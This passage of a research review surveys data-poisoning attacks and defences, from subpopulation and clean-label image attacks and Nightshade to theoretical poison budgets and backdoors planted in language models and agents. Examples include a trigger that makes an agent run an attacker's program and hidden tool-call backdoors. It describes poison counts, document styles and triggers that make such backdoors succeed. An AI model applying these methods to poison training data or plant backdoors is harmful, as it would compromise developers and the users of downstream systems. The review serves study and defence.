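| Film reviews, BERT language model | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

*Drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters. Results from Jagielski and colleagues, who retrained every layer of each model.*

For the large network on CIFAR-10, α = 1 means about 180 poison examples per group, or 0.7% of the training set. Accuracy outside the group fell by only 1.3 points on average. But these figures come from the five worst of 100 groups, each tested on roughly a hundred pictures, so luck probably inflates them somewhat.

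The attack works best on groups that the victim's own network already represents as groups. When the attacker clustered raw pixels instead of the small network's last layer, the drop at α = 1 was 18.7 points instead of 32.7. When the attacker formed clusters with a different network design from the victim's, the drop for the large network shrank from about 62 points to 16, and a larger budget did not help.

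Jagielski and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack that used gradient matching to target 30 CIFAR-10 pictures at once with 500 poison images. The model mislabelled 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster and 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class. So similar targets are easier to shift together, but the attack fell far short of shifting a whole group, even though the attacker knew the exact targets in advance.

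### An argument that no filter can stop it

Suppose a training set has 20 examples from one group, all labelled A, and an attacker adds 20 more from the same group, all labelled B. A learner that chooses each group's label using only that group's examples now has a tie, and nothing in the data shows which 20 labels the attacker added.

Jagielski and colleagues state this as an impossibility theorem. They assume that the data falls into k non-overlapping groups, that there are two possible labels, and that the learner knows which group each input belongs to and gives each group its most common label. The smallest group has at most n/k of the n training examples, so n/k poison examples are always enough to leave the learner with at best an even chance of keeping the right label for that group.

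The number of poison examples needed can be much lower if the groups differ in size. With 1,000 training examples and five groups, the general bound is 200. But if one group makes up 1% of the population, there is a more than 99% chance that the training set will contain at most 20 of its members, so 20 poison examples are enough.

Nearest-neighbour methods fit these assumptions, as do some linear models with more weights than training examples. Neural networks in general are only conjectured to fit them. The experiments suggest that they fit loosely, because no group's accuracy fell to zero even at α = 2, where wrong labels outnumber right ones two to one.

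The theorem also covers only automatic defences. A person who checks some labels by hand can break the tie. The argument relies on wrong labels, so it does not apply to clean-label poisoning.

A filter can make poisoning worse. In a toy example, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 poisoned examples to a group of 20 honest ones. A filter that discards the examples the model fits worst then removed the honest ones, because the model had fit the poisoned majority.

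### Which groups are easiest to shift

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found that very small groups were hard to poison, although the theorem suggests they should be the easiest. The paper reports 1,626 poisoning experiments on personal records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by annotations. The attack flipped labels already in the training set, so it is not clean-label either. Even at high poisoning rates, average accuracy on the smallest groups fell by only 4 percentage points for comments and 9 for photographs. The models apparently did not treat such a group as a unit, so the wrong labels did not spread to its unseen members.

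The damage was greater in larger models. At α = 2, where two thirds of the group's labels were wrong, it was 89% greater in the largest model than in the smallest for the personal records, 45% for the comments and 22% for the photographs. At α = 1, there was no difference for the photographs.

Model size mattered most for mid-sized groups. Poisoning a group of 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhists lowered accuracy on that group by 2 points for BERT Tiny, the smallest language model tested, and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. For the largest groups, all the models lost about the same amount of accuracy. This is plausibly because a flexible model can change its boundary around one group without affecting the neighbouring ones, whereas a rigid model needs so much poison that its boundary shifts only when the group is large.

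Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied the most rigid case, linear classifiers. They searched for the smallest poison set that made the classifier mislabel half of a group. Their attacker chose both the features and the labels of the poison examples, so the labels did not have to be honest. The best predictor of the required budget was

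min L(h) − L(h₀),

where L is the loss on the clean data, h₀ is the clean model, and h can be any of the candidate classifiers that mislabel at least half of the group. In words, it measures how much the rest of the data resists the change. Suppose class A lies at 0 on the number line and class B has one group at 6 and another at 10. Moving the boundary from 5 to 7 captures the group at 6 and nothing else. No boundary that captures the group at 10 from that side can spare the group at 6, so the second attack meets more resistance.

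Rose and colleagues illustrate attacks on four groups in artificial data with well-separated classes. The poison needed ranged from 5% to 36% of the size of the training set. Neither the size of the group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted this amount well. In census data, two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The attack needed poison equal to 7% of the training set for the women listed as "not in family" and 2% for those listed as "unmarried".

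Gupta and colleagues found that poisoning tended to harm larger groups more, but they also used more poison on larger groups, and they used neural networks. An attacker or defender who knows only a group's description and size therefore has little basis for guessing how vulnerable it is.

### Changing what "dog" produces

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures and generate pictures from written prompts. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) poisoned such models so that a prompt for a dog would produce, for example, a cat. The attacker can add captioned pictures to the training data but does not alter the training process or the user's prompts.

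They argue that these models are vulnerable because of *concept sparsity*: few of the training images are associated with any given concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned pictures, only about 0.1% are associated with "dog", and more than 92% of nouns are each associated with less than 0.04%. Even if pictures captioned with related words count too, over 92% of concepts are each linked to less than 0.2% of the data.

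Even 0.04% of 600 million pictures is 240,000, but Shan and colleagues' poison competed with far fewer clean examples in each training run. They trained one model from scratch on a million pictures, of which an average of 2,260 related to each concept they attacked. They also took three public models, which had already seen an average of 986,000 relevant pictures per concept, and trained them further on 100,000 new pictures plus the poison. A noun found in 0.04% of captions would appear in the captions of only about 40 of those new pictures, so the poison can easily outnumber the new clean examples, although it still has to override what the model learned earlier.

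The simplest attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The model trained from scratch failed to produce the requested concept 77% of the time with 500 such pairs and 92% with 1,000. The public models failed 85% of the time with about 750 pairs and more than 90% with 1,000. These captions are plainly wrong, and a program that checks whether captions match pictures caught 89% of the pairs while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

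Nightshade needs far fewer pictures, and its captions are correct. To make "dog" produce cats, the attacker

1. collects captioned photographs of dogs and keeps those whose captions are closest in meaning to the word "dog";
2. asks a public image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times, which gives a set of typical cats, called anchors;
3. slightly alters each dog photograph until its features match those of one anchor.

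The third step is a feature collision, except that the search penalises an alteration only when its estimated visibility to a person exceeds a set limit. The altered image still looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, so this is clean-label poisoning, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. An image generator goes from words to features, so a request for a dog yields a cat. The same pairing would make a classifier, which goes from features to labels, label cats as "dog".

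About 50 of these pictures made the attack succeed 70% to 80% of the time, and 200 made it succeed more than 84% of the time on all four models. The collision itself probably does little to reduce the number of pictures needed, since Shan and colleagues needed 800 when they altered pictures with the method of Glaze, an earlier tool that protects artists' styles. They attribute Nightshade's efficiency to consistency. Focused captions and typical anchors all push the model's weights in the same direction, while ordinary pictures of dogs vary too much to do so.

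Whether the popular figure of 100 poisoned pictures is enough depends on how much clean data the model sees. In tests on models trained from scratch, the number needed for 90% success stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held at the scale of LAION-Aesthetic, a concept with 240,000 related pictures would need 4,800 poisoned ones. This extrapolates far beyond the range Shan and colleagues tested, but it suggests that 100 pictures would not be enough against a large model trained from scratch.

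### What counted as success, and how far the effect spread

Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each poisoned concept and labelled them with an automatic classifier. An attack succeeded on a picture if the classifier assigned any label other than the requested concept, even if that label wasn't the attacker's choice. By this measure, clean models failed less than 8% of the time. In a separate study, 185 people rated how well the prompt described the pictures, and any picture they rated "not very accurate" or worse counted as a success. The simple mislabelling attack generally had higher success rates when judged by people than by the classifier.

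Both measures show that the model has lost the old concept, but not how often it has acquired the new one. The study's sample pictures do show the concept the attacker chose once more than about 100 poisoned pictures are used. Some pictures that still passed as dogs were badly drawn, including one of a dog with six legs.

The damage extended to concepts the attacker had not targeted. Shan and colleagues call this bleed-through, and they measured it by the distance between two concepts in the feature space of the model's text encoder.

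| Distance from poisoned concept | Concepts at that distance | 100 poison images | 300 poison images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

*Success rates from Shan and colleagues on SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, by the classifier's judgement.*

Poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky", so a user could not avoid the problem by rewording the prompt. The rates in the last row are no higher than those of clean models. This looks much more like moving a whole region of a concept than the attacks on single pictures did. Just flipping the target was often enough to undo those attacks. Distance between words in the text encoder does not fully explain which concepts are affected. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed pictures in the style of Michael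 Whelan, a fantasy painter whose name is not close to that phrase in the encoder.

When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, SDXL's pictures of everything got worse. At 500 concepts, its output was close to random noise. Shan and colleagues call 250 attacks a moderate number, but those attacks added 25,000 poisoned pictures to 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the new training data was poisoned.

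The effect on a single concept lasted. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

### Detecting and removing the changes

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free program for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. They also tested several defences. The program that had detected 89% of the mislabelled pairs detected only 47% of Nightshade's pairs, and removing those lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing the captions with automatically generated ones lowered it by less than 6 points, because the captioning program also identified the images as dogs.

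They added that even a perfect detector would help artists, because developers would leave the protected pictures out. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, undermined that argument by removing the alterations, which makes the pictures usable again. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the method. A neural network learns to ignore a picture's content and reproduce only the alteration. A program then measures the entropy of that output, roughly how irregular it is, to decide whether the picture is protected. If it is, the program subtracts the reproduced alteration from the picture.

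According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) concludes that such tools offer "only a false sense of protection". That is fair for the alterations the team tested, but LightShed learned from publicly available examples of them, so a sufficiently different method might get past it until someone retrained it.

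In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) defended a narrower kind of training, in which a finished generator learns one new word from a few pictures. Such generators learn by predicting the noise added to pictures. They found that poison acts mainly when there is little noise, so their defence trains only on very noisy versions. It also compresses the pictures first and ignores areas outside the object of interest. It outperformed earlier defences against six kinds of poison. A developer could hardly train a whole generator this way, because the model also has to learn from less noisy versions to draw fine detail.

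It is unknown whether Nightshade still works on current image generators. Shan and colleagues tested it on models from 2023 and earlier, and the later work described here is about detecting and removing alterations. The effect may be weaker on newer models because the collision depends on image features, which these models may compute differently, and because they may be trained on more clean pictures of each concept. However, attacks using 200 poison images made for one of the four original models succeeded 72% to 90% of the time on the others.

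### Models that match or describe pictures

Poisoning a model like CLIP can take even fewer examples when the goal is narrower than redefining a concept. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed that three poisoned image-caption pairs among three million could make such a model misclassify one chosen picture. It took 300 pairs to plant a backdoor that made the model misclassify pictures containing a small patch. Both attacks pair pictures with captions that name the wrong class, so the labels are not clean.

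Shadowcast, which Xu, Yao and colleagues presented in 2024, comes closer. It attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and its captions match what a person sees. To make a model mistake one politician for another, the attacker takes correctly captioned photographs of the second and alters them so that their features resemble the first's. The model learns to link the first politician's features to the second one's name, so it misidentifies the first politician even in new, unaltered photographs. As few as 50 poison examples could be enough. The attack can also change how a model describes something, for example by making it present junk food as healthy.

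### Using a concept as a trigger

An attacker can also leave a concept intact and use it as the trigger of a backdoor. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score how strongly a concept, such as a dog, appears in each training picture. They added the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" to the captions of pictures that scored above a threshold, and left the pictures unchanged. After training, the vision-language model LLaVA added the phrase to 96% to 100% of its captions for pictures with the concept, across three datasets.

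These captions are deliberately misleading, and the attacker also controls the training process, so they can give the poisoned examples extra weight. In a test on a different model with 30,000 training pairs, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 2% (about 300 to 600 pairs) increased the success rate from 17% to 60% when the trigger was a uniform.

The backdoored model must still recognise dogs to add the phrase at the right times. The boundary between dogs and other things can stay where it was, while the model's response to dogs changes. If the model's concept of a dog has moved, some dogs no longer count as dogs, or other animals now do. A developer who checks only whether the model can identify dogs might catch the moved concept but miss the backdoor.

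The usual vocabulary does not distinguish the two. Fendley and colleagues say that an attack has an "identity trigger" when the attacker does not have to alter the input, which covers the concept backdoor as well as subpopulation attacks and Nightshade. Telling them apart requires testing both what the model still recognises and what it outputs.

Shen and colleagues' second attack is closer to redefinition. They removed every example that mentioned cats from the training data, then trained the model to suppress the internal signals most closely associated with the word "cat". Afterwards, the model often called cats dogs or other animals. Depending on the dataset, it left out the word in 34% to 99% of the cases where the clean model had used it. The attack used no pictures of cats, but it required control of the training process, so it provides little evidence of what an attacker could achieve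 by adding examples.

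## What is the smallest number of examples that can work?

The attacks tried so far have used anywhere from a single picture to a fifth of the new training data. A better attack might need fewer examples, so experiments alone cannot establish a minimum. Theorists have instead asked how many poison examples the best possible learner could tolerate.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poison examples, where N is the size of its training set and n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to get a particular input right. If N = 50,000 and n = 500, the limit is about 100, up to a constant factor that the conjecture leaves open. The intuition is that with 100 poison examples in the training set, a random sample of 500 would contain one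 on average, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

More exactly, n is the smallest number of examples with which some learner gives the input its most likely label with at least a fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker can reduce any learner to chance on that input by changing, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. This attacker knows how the clean data is distributed, can add or remove examples, and can use any labels. The limit differs between inputs. A handwritten 8 is harder to learn than a 1, so an attack on the 8 should need fewer poisoned examples. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed more often on pictures that clean networks learn late.

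To see why we divide by n, suppose two possible worlds call for different labels on the target but produce almost the same data, with distributions that differ by 0.2%. A learner needs at least roughly 1/0.002 = 500 examples to tell the worlds apart, because a smaller sample usually contains nothing that distinguishes them. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing 0.2% of it, or 100 examples out of 50,000.

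Wang and colleagues analyse three idealised cases. In the easiest, the learner has perfect features for k classes and only has to match labels to classes. It needs about k examples, and changing about N/k of its N training examples breaks it. In the hardest, the m possible inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise each one, so m replaces k in both formulas.

The third case is the most relevant to concept boundaries. Each class is a round, normally distributed cloud of points, and the target lies at distance d₁ from the nearest centre and d₂ from the next. Δ measures the difference between two such clouds whose centres are d₂ − d₁ apart, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With k classes, changing a fraction of about Δ/k of the training set is enough to defeat any learner on that target. For ten classes and 50,000 examples, that is about 1,900 examples if d₂ − d₁ is 1,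 but only about 200 if it is 0.1. These figures also leave out a constant, but they show that targets near a boundary need far fewer changed examples.

The link to n is looser in this third case because the proof shows only that a learner needs at least about k/Δ clean examples. It may need many more, since telling apart two clouds with nearby centres usually takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples. If so, the conjectured limit N/n would be lower than the dose that Wang and colleagues prove sufficient. Nobody appears to have proved the conjecture for neural networks on real data either.

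The result is firmer for errors averaged over all inputs. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, 2022) proves that when an attacker can replace a share η of the training set, the lowest achievable error is of order dη. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the learner's candidate rules can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight boundaries in a plane. To reach an error of ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε clean examples and can tolerate a poisoned share of about ε/d, so the tolerable share is again roughly the reciprocal of the number of examples needed.

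That theorem assumes that one of the candidate rules fits the clean data perfectly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) drops that assumption and proves that the best achievable extra error is then of order √(dη), which only learners that make some random choices can achieve. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, this is about 10% instead of 1%, ignoring constants. Hanneke shows that for any deterministic learner, some attack raises the error to at least twice that of the best rule.

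These limits all apply to the best possible learner, and ordinary learners can fail with far fewer added examples. One way to get near the limit is to split the 50,000 examples into 100 groups of 500, train a model on each group, and combine their predictions by vote. Each added example affects only one group, so if all 100 models would otherwise be right, an attacker has to add at least 50 examples to change the outcome. Shafahi and colleagues' network had no such protection, and it failed with one poison image among 1,801.

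### When every added label is correct

The attacker in the conjecture can give added examples any label. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) instead requires every added example to have its true label, and assumes that one of the learner's candidate rules is perfect. The paper measures the *attackable rate*, the share of test inputs for which some set of correctly labelled additions would make the learner wrong. If a learner always picks a rule that fits all its data, such additions cannot raise its overall error much, but its attackable rate can still reach 100%.

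Suppose a learner assumes that the positive points on a line from 0 to 1 form a single interval, when in fact every point is negative. Given negative examples at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, it labels the longest gap, from 0 to 0.3, as positive. To get 0.6 labelled positive, an attacker adds correctly labelled negatives at 0.1 and 0.9. The longest gap is now from 0.5 to 0.75, which includes 0.6, although neither added point is near 0.6. No number of correct examples would work against a more cautious learner that labels only the shortest interval covering its positive examples as positive, because every correct example here is negative.

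Blum and colleagues prove that no learner of straight boundaries in two or more dimensions can keep the attackable rate low if the classes have no gap between them and the attacker can add any number of points. In their three-dimensional example, the data lies on a sphere, which the true boundary cuts in a circle. All the training examples are positive and lie on that circle. The attacker draws a second circle that touches the first only at the target, and adds points from it, whose true label is negative. Either circle could be the true boundary, and the target is on both, so the learner misclassifies the target half the time.

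A gap between the classes makes learning possible again, but the number of clean examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The support vector machine, a standard method that chooses the boundary with the widest gap, can require exponentially many clean examples even when the attacker adds a single point. Blum and colleagues' bound, which is for data constructed to be difficult, is about 1.2 million training examples to keep the attackable rate at 1% in 2,048 dimensions, the number of features in Shafahi and colleagues' network. For 512 dimensions, the same bound is only 13 examples.

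This attack uses a single intermediate example, which lies just on the negative side of the true boundary and closer to the target than any positive training example is. Such a point is easy to find in high dimensions because the positive examples are almost at right angles to one another and leave most of the space around the target empty.

Blum and colleagues also consider an attacker who can add at most t examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, about dt/ε training examples are then enough to keep the attackable rate at ε, and for some sets of rules every learner needs that many. A learner with N training examples can therefore withstand about Nε/d poison examples. This is the same scaling as before, so in the worst case, requiring correct labels hardly raises the number of examples an attacker needs.

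### One example, if it is extreme enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that one example can also be enough for an attacker who, unlike the one in Blum and colleagues' work, has seen none of the training set. The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the model give any input a chosen label once the attacker adds a fixed pattern, called the trigger. To create it, the attacker picks a random direction and adds one training example in that direction with the chosen label. The trigger is a multiple of that example.

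For a linear classifier, the length r of the poison example must satisfy

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the number of training examples, R is the length of the longest honest input, and C sets how much fitting the data counts in training relative to keeping the model's weights small. τ is an upper limit on how closely any honest input lines up with the chosen direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to most data, so τ is small. The attacker must know R, n, C and a bound on the model's outputs.

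For large n, the required length is roughly nτR, so the attacker compensates for having only one poison example by making it very long. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training inputs of 3,072 values each, τ would have to be about 0.09. The poison example would then be more than 4,000 times as long as any clean input, which is too large for any image file to store.

Much shorter examples worked in practice. On CIFAR-10, where the victim was a neural network, and on two other datasets, the poison example was at most as long as the longest honest input. However, the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length, so an attacker could not simply add it to an ordinary picture. Peinemann and colleagues did not test whether a filter would detect such examples. Their poison is also not clean-label, because the attacker chooses the label and no label is correct for a random direction.

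If the clean data does not use the chosen direction at all, as with a pixel that is black in every picture, the required length is only 1/√C, however large the training set, because no clean example counteracts the change. The poisoned classifier also classifies clean inputs exactly as before. Shafahi and colleagues' one-image attack was similar, since the last layer had hundreds of directions that no clean training image used. Peinemann and colleagues also prove a version for simple neural networks, but it requires very wide layers and weights that change little during training.

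*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* has a formula for less extreme cases. It concerns m nearly identical, mislabelled examples in kernel regression, a method that imitates very wide networks. Their effect on a nearby target is proportional to

m / (nλ + km),

where λ is the strength of the penalty on complicated fits and k is a constant that depends on the kernel. The effect reaches half its maximum at m = nλ/k. With k = 1 and λ = 0.001, that is 50 examples in a training set of 50,000 and 500 in one of 500,000, a fixed share. But if the developer reduces λ in proportion as the dataset grows, the number stays at 50. The same attack can therefore need a fixed share or a fixed count, depending on how the learner is set up.

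### Two hundred and fifty documents

This difference matters for language models because even 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

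Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

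Models of every size passed this threshold with 250 documents, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues trained three models in each setting. They also gave the two smaller sizes half or double the usual amount of clean text, which made little difference.

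They found the same pattern when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poison examples the model had been trained on, while their share of the data hardly mattered between 0.1% and 5%. Putting more poison examples in each training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behavior. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

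Clean text probably did so little to dilute the poison because it did not contain the trigger. As with the pixel that is always black, nothing in the clean data counteracts the poison. An attacker who wants to change what "dog" means has to counter the effect of every correctly labeled picture of a dog, and Nightshade needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. So the figure of 250 documents is poor evidence about how many examples it takes to move an existing boundary.

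The number also depends on the behavior. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool, and counted a run as a success only if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, so this is a narrow test of whether the share of poison examples matters.

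An attacker using the public web would also have to post far more documents than need to reach the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated adding comments to web pages and running the pages through a standard pipeline for collecting and filtering training data. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would reach the final dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents in.

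### Does a larger model need more poison or less?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful aim, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a program from the attacker's server whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer.

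Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them contained the attacker's command. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% for the 4-billion model. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, about 8% of the 4-billion model's responses would contain the command. Prompts differ, so the true share is at least that high, but it could be far below 92.7%.

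The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. These results come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. When the documents instead showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the success rate for the largest model was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule as a fact from prose, which later training does not correct, whereas clean conversations can overwrite behavior it learned by imitating other conversations.

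Souly and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference, while Hu and colleagues found that it made a large one. The results are compatible because Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on more clean text with the same poison, whereas Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same data. A larger model might learn more from each poison document, which would offset any dilution by the extra clean text. Gibberish may also be so easy to learn that even the smallest model learned it fully, so larger models couldn't do better.

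250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested a version with a rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues used, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries each. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the rate averaged 10.5% over three training runs and was 20.0% in the one run that Hu and colleagues compare with the smaller amounts. They trained only one model at each smaller amount, and poisoning 0.01% of the data, or about 50,000 documents, gave a rate of 0.8%, lower than with 2,500 documents, so the exact values of the low rates are not reliable.

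Other studies disagree about the effect of model size. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behavior from poisoned data faster. But when Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make models favor one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, the effect was similar across sizes at first. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Clean training may remove a preference between two companies more easily than a response to a rare trigger, but neither study tested this.

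For an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general, there may be no minimum. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a language model's perplexity on clean text rises smoothly as a power of the poisoned share of the data. They prove that in a well-behaved learner the damage should grow with the square of that share, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length.

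### When clean data makes the poison work

In these experiments, clean data at most diluted the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the poison has almost no effect without clean data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 examples containing no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from data unrelated to those habits if both models started from the same weights.

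A copy of the original model trained on these 5,000 poisoned examples never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and for none that did not. Training just as long on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps were not the cause. Without the added lists, even 20 times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4% German answers.

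Their proposed explanation is that the poison is ambiguous. Every poison example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could link the German habit to either. The task makes up much more of the input, so the model can fit the poison with a smaller change by linking the habit to the task. Ordinary questions don't contain the task, so the habit doesn't appear. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which leaves only the name to explain the habit.

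Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression in which u is the part of the habit that the model attributes to the task and v is the part it attributes to the name. With n_p poison examples and n_c clean ones, training minimises

n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + n_c)u² + cv².

The first term is small when u and v together account for the habit. The constants a and c represent the model's reluctance to change its response to the task and to the name, and a is much smaller than c. Setting the slopes to zero gives

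v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)),

which is the strength of the habit when a question contains the name but not the task. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. For 5,000 poison examples, v is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. With only 50 poison examples it stays at 3% however much clean data there is. The formula therefore also implies a minimum amount of poison, and in the German experiment that minimum was about 500 examples.

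The clean data has to resemble the poison. The full formula multiplies n_c by a factor q, between 0 and 1, that measures how similar the two tasks are. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The answers also disappeared in every setting where they removed the names, because nothing was left to distinguish the poison from the clean examples.

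The effect also occurs outside this unusual kind of learning. When Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7, a small classifier labelled 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

The regression explains the effect only partly. It cannot explain why a second model learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poison examples with no clean data, or why the effect depends on the training algorithm. Clarke and colleagues have not tested pretraining. A pretraining set probably always contains plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, which may be why Souly and colleagues saw no benefit from adding more. The result matters most for someone who tests a suspicious batch of fine-tuning data by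 training on it alone, because a harmless outcome does not show that the batch is safe when mixed with other data.

### Budgets side by side

| Study | Setting | Aim | Labels | Poison examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | Anomaly detector, 250 training points | Get one exploit accepted | None | 2% to 35% of the points | Detector accepts the exploit |
| Carlini | CIFAR-10, mostly unlabelled | One picture | None | About 50 | Exact label, 17 of 24 attempts |
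| Shafahi and colleagues | Known frozen network, 1,801 images | One picture | Correct | 1 | Wrong label, all 1,099 attempts |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Unknown frozen networks, 500 images | One picture | Correct | 5 | 43% of attempts |
| Geiping and colleagues | CIFAR-10, training from scratch | One picture | Correct | 500 | Exact label, 90% of attempts |
| Jagielski and colleagues | CIFAR-10, large pretrained network | Natural group | Wrong | About 180 | Accuracy down 62 points in the five worst-hit groups |
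| Shan and colleagues | Image generators | Whole concept | Correct | 200 | Requested concept missing from over 84% of pictures |
| Carlini and Terzis | Image-caption model, 3 million pairs | One picture | Wrong | 3 | Chosen picture misclassified |
| Peinemann and colleagues | Linear models and small networks | Backdoor | Set by attacker | 1 | All test inputs with the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after trigger | None | 250 | Perplexity up by more than 50 |
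| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion parameters | Harmful command, ordinary trigger | None | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts, any of 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Same, one model | Harmful command, rare trigger | None | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, any of 32 tries |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Secret tool call | Set by attacker | About 1,000 | Works at least 90% of the time |
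| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | German after trigger | Ordinary-looking answers | 5,000, plus 100,000 clean | 72% of answers with the trigger |

*"None" means that the data has no separate labels, or that the attacker adds examples without them.*

The rows with a budget of one can't be compared directly because the attacks work under different conditions. Shafahi and colleagues' image changes the model's answer to an unaltered picture, but making it requires a copy of the victim's network. Peinemann and colleagues' example doesn't require a copy, but it works only on inputs to which the attacker has added the trigger. The attacks with budgets of 3 and 180 both use wrong labels, so they can't be compared with the clean-label rows.

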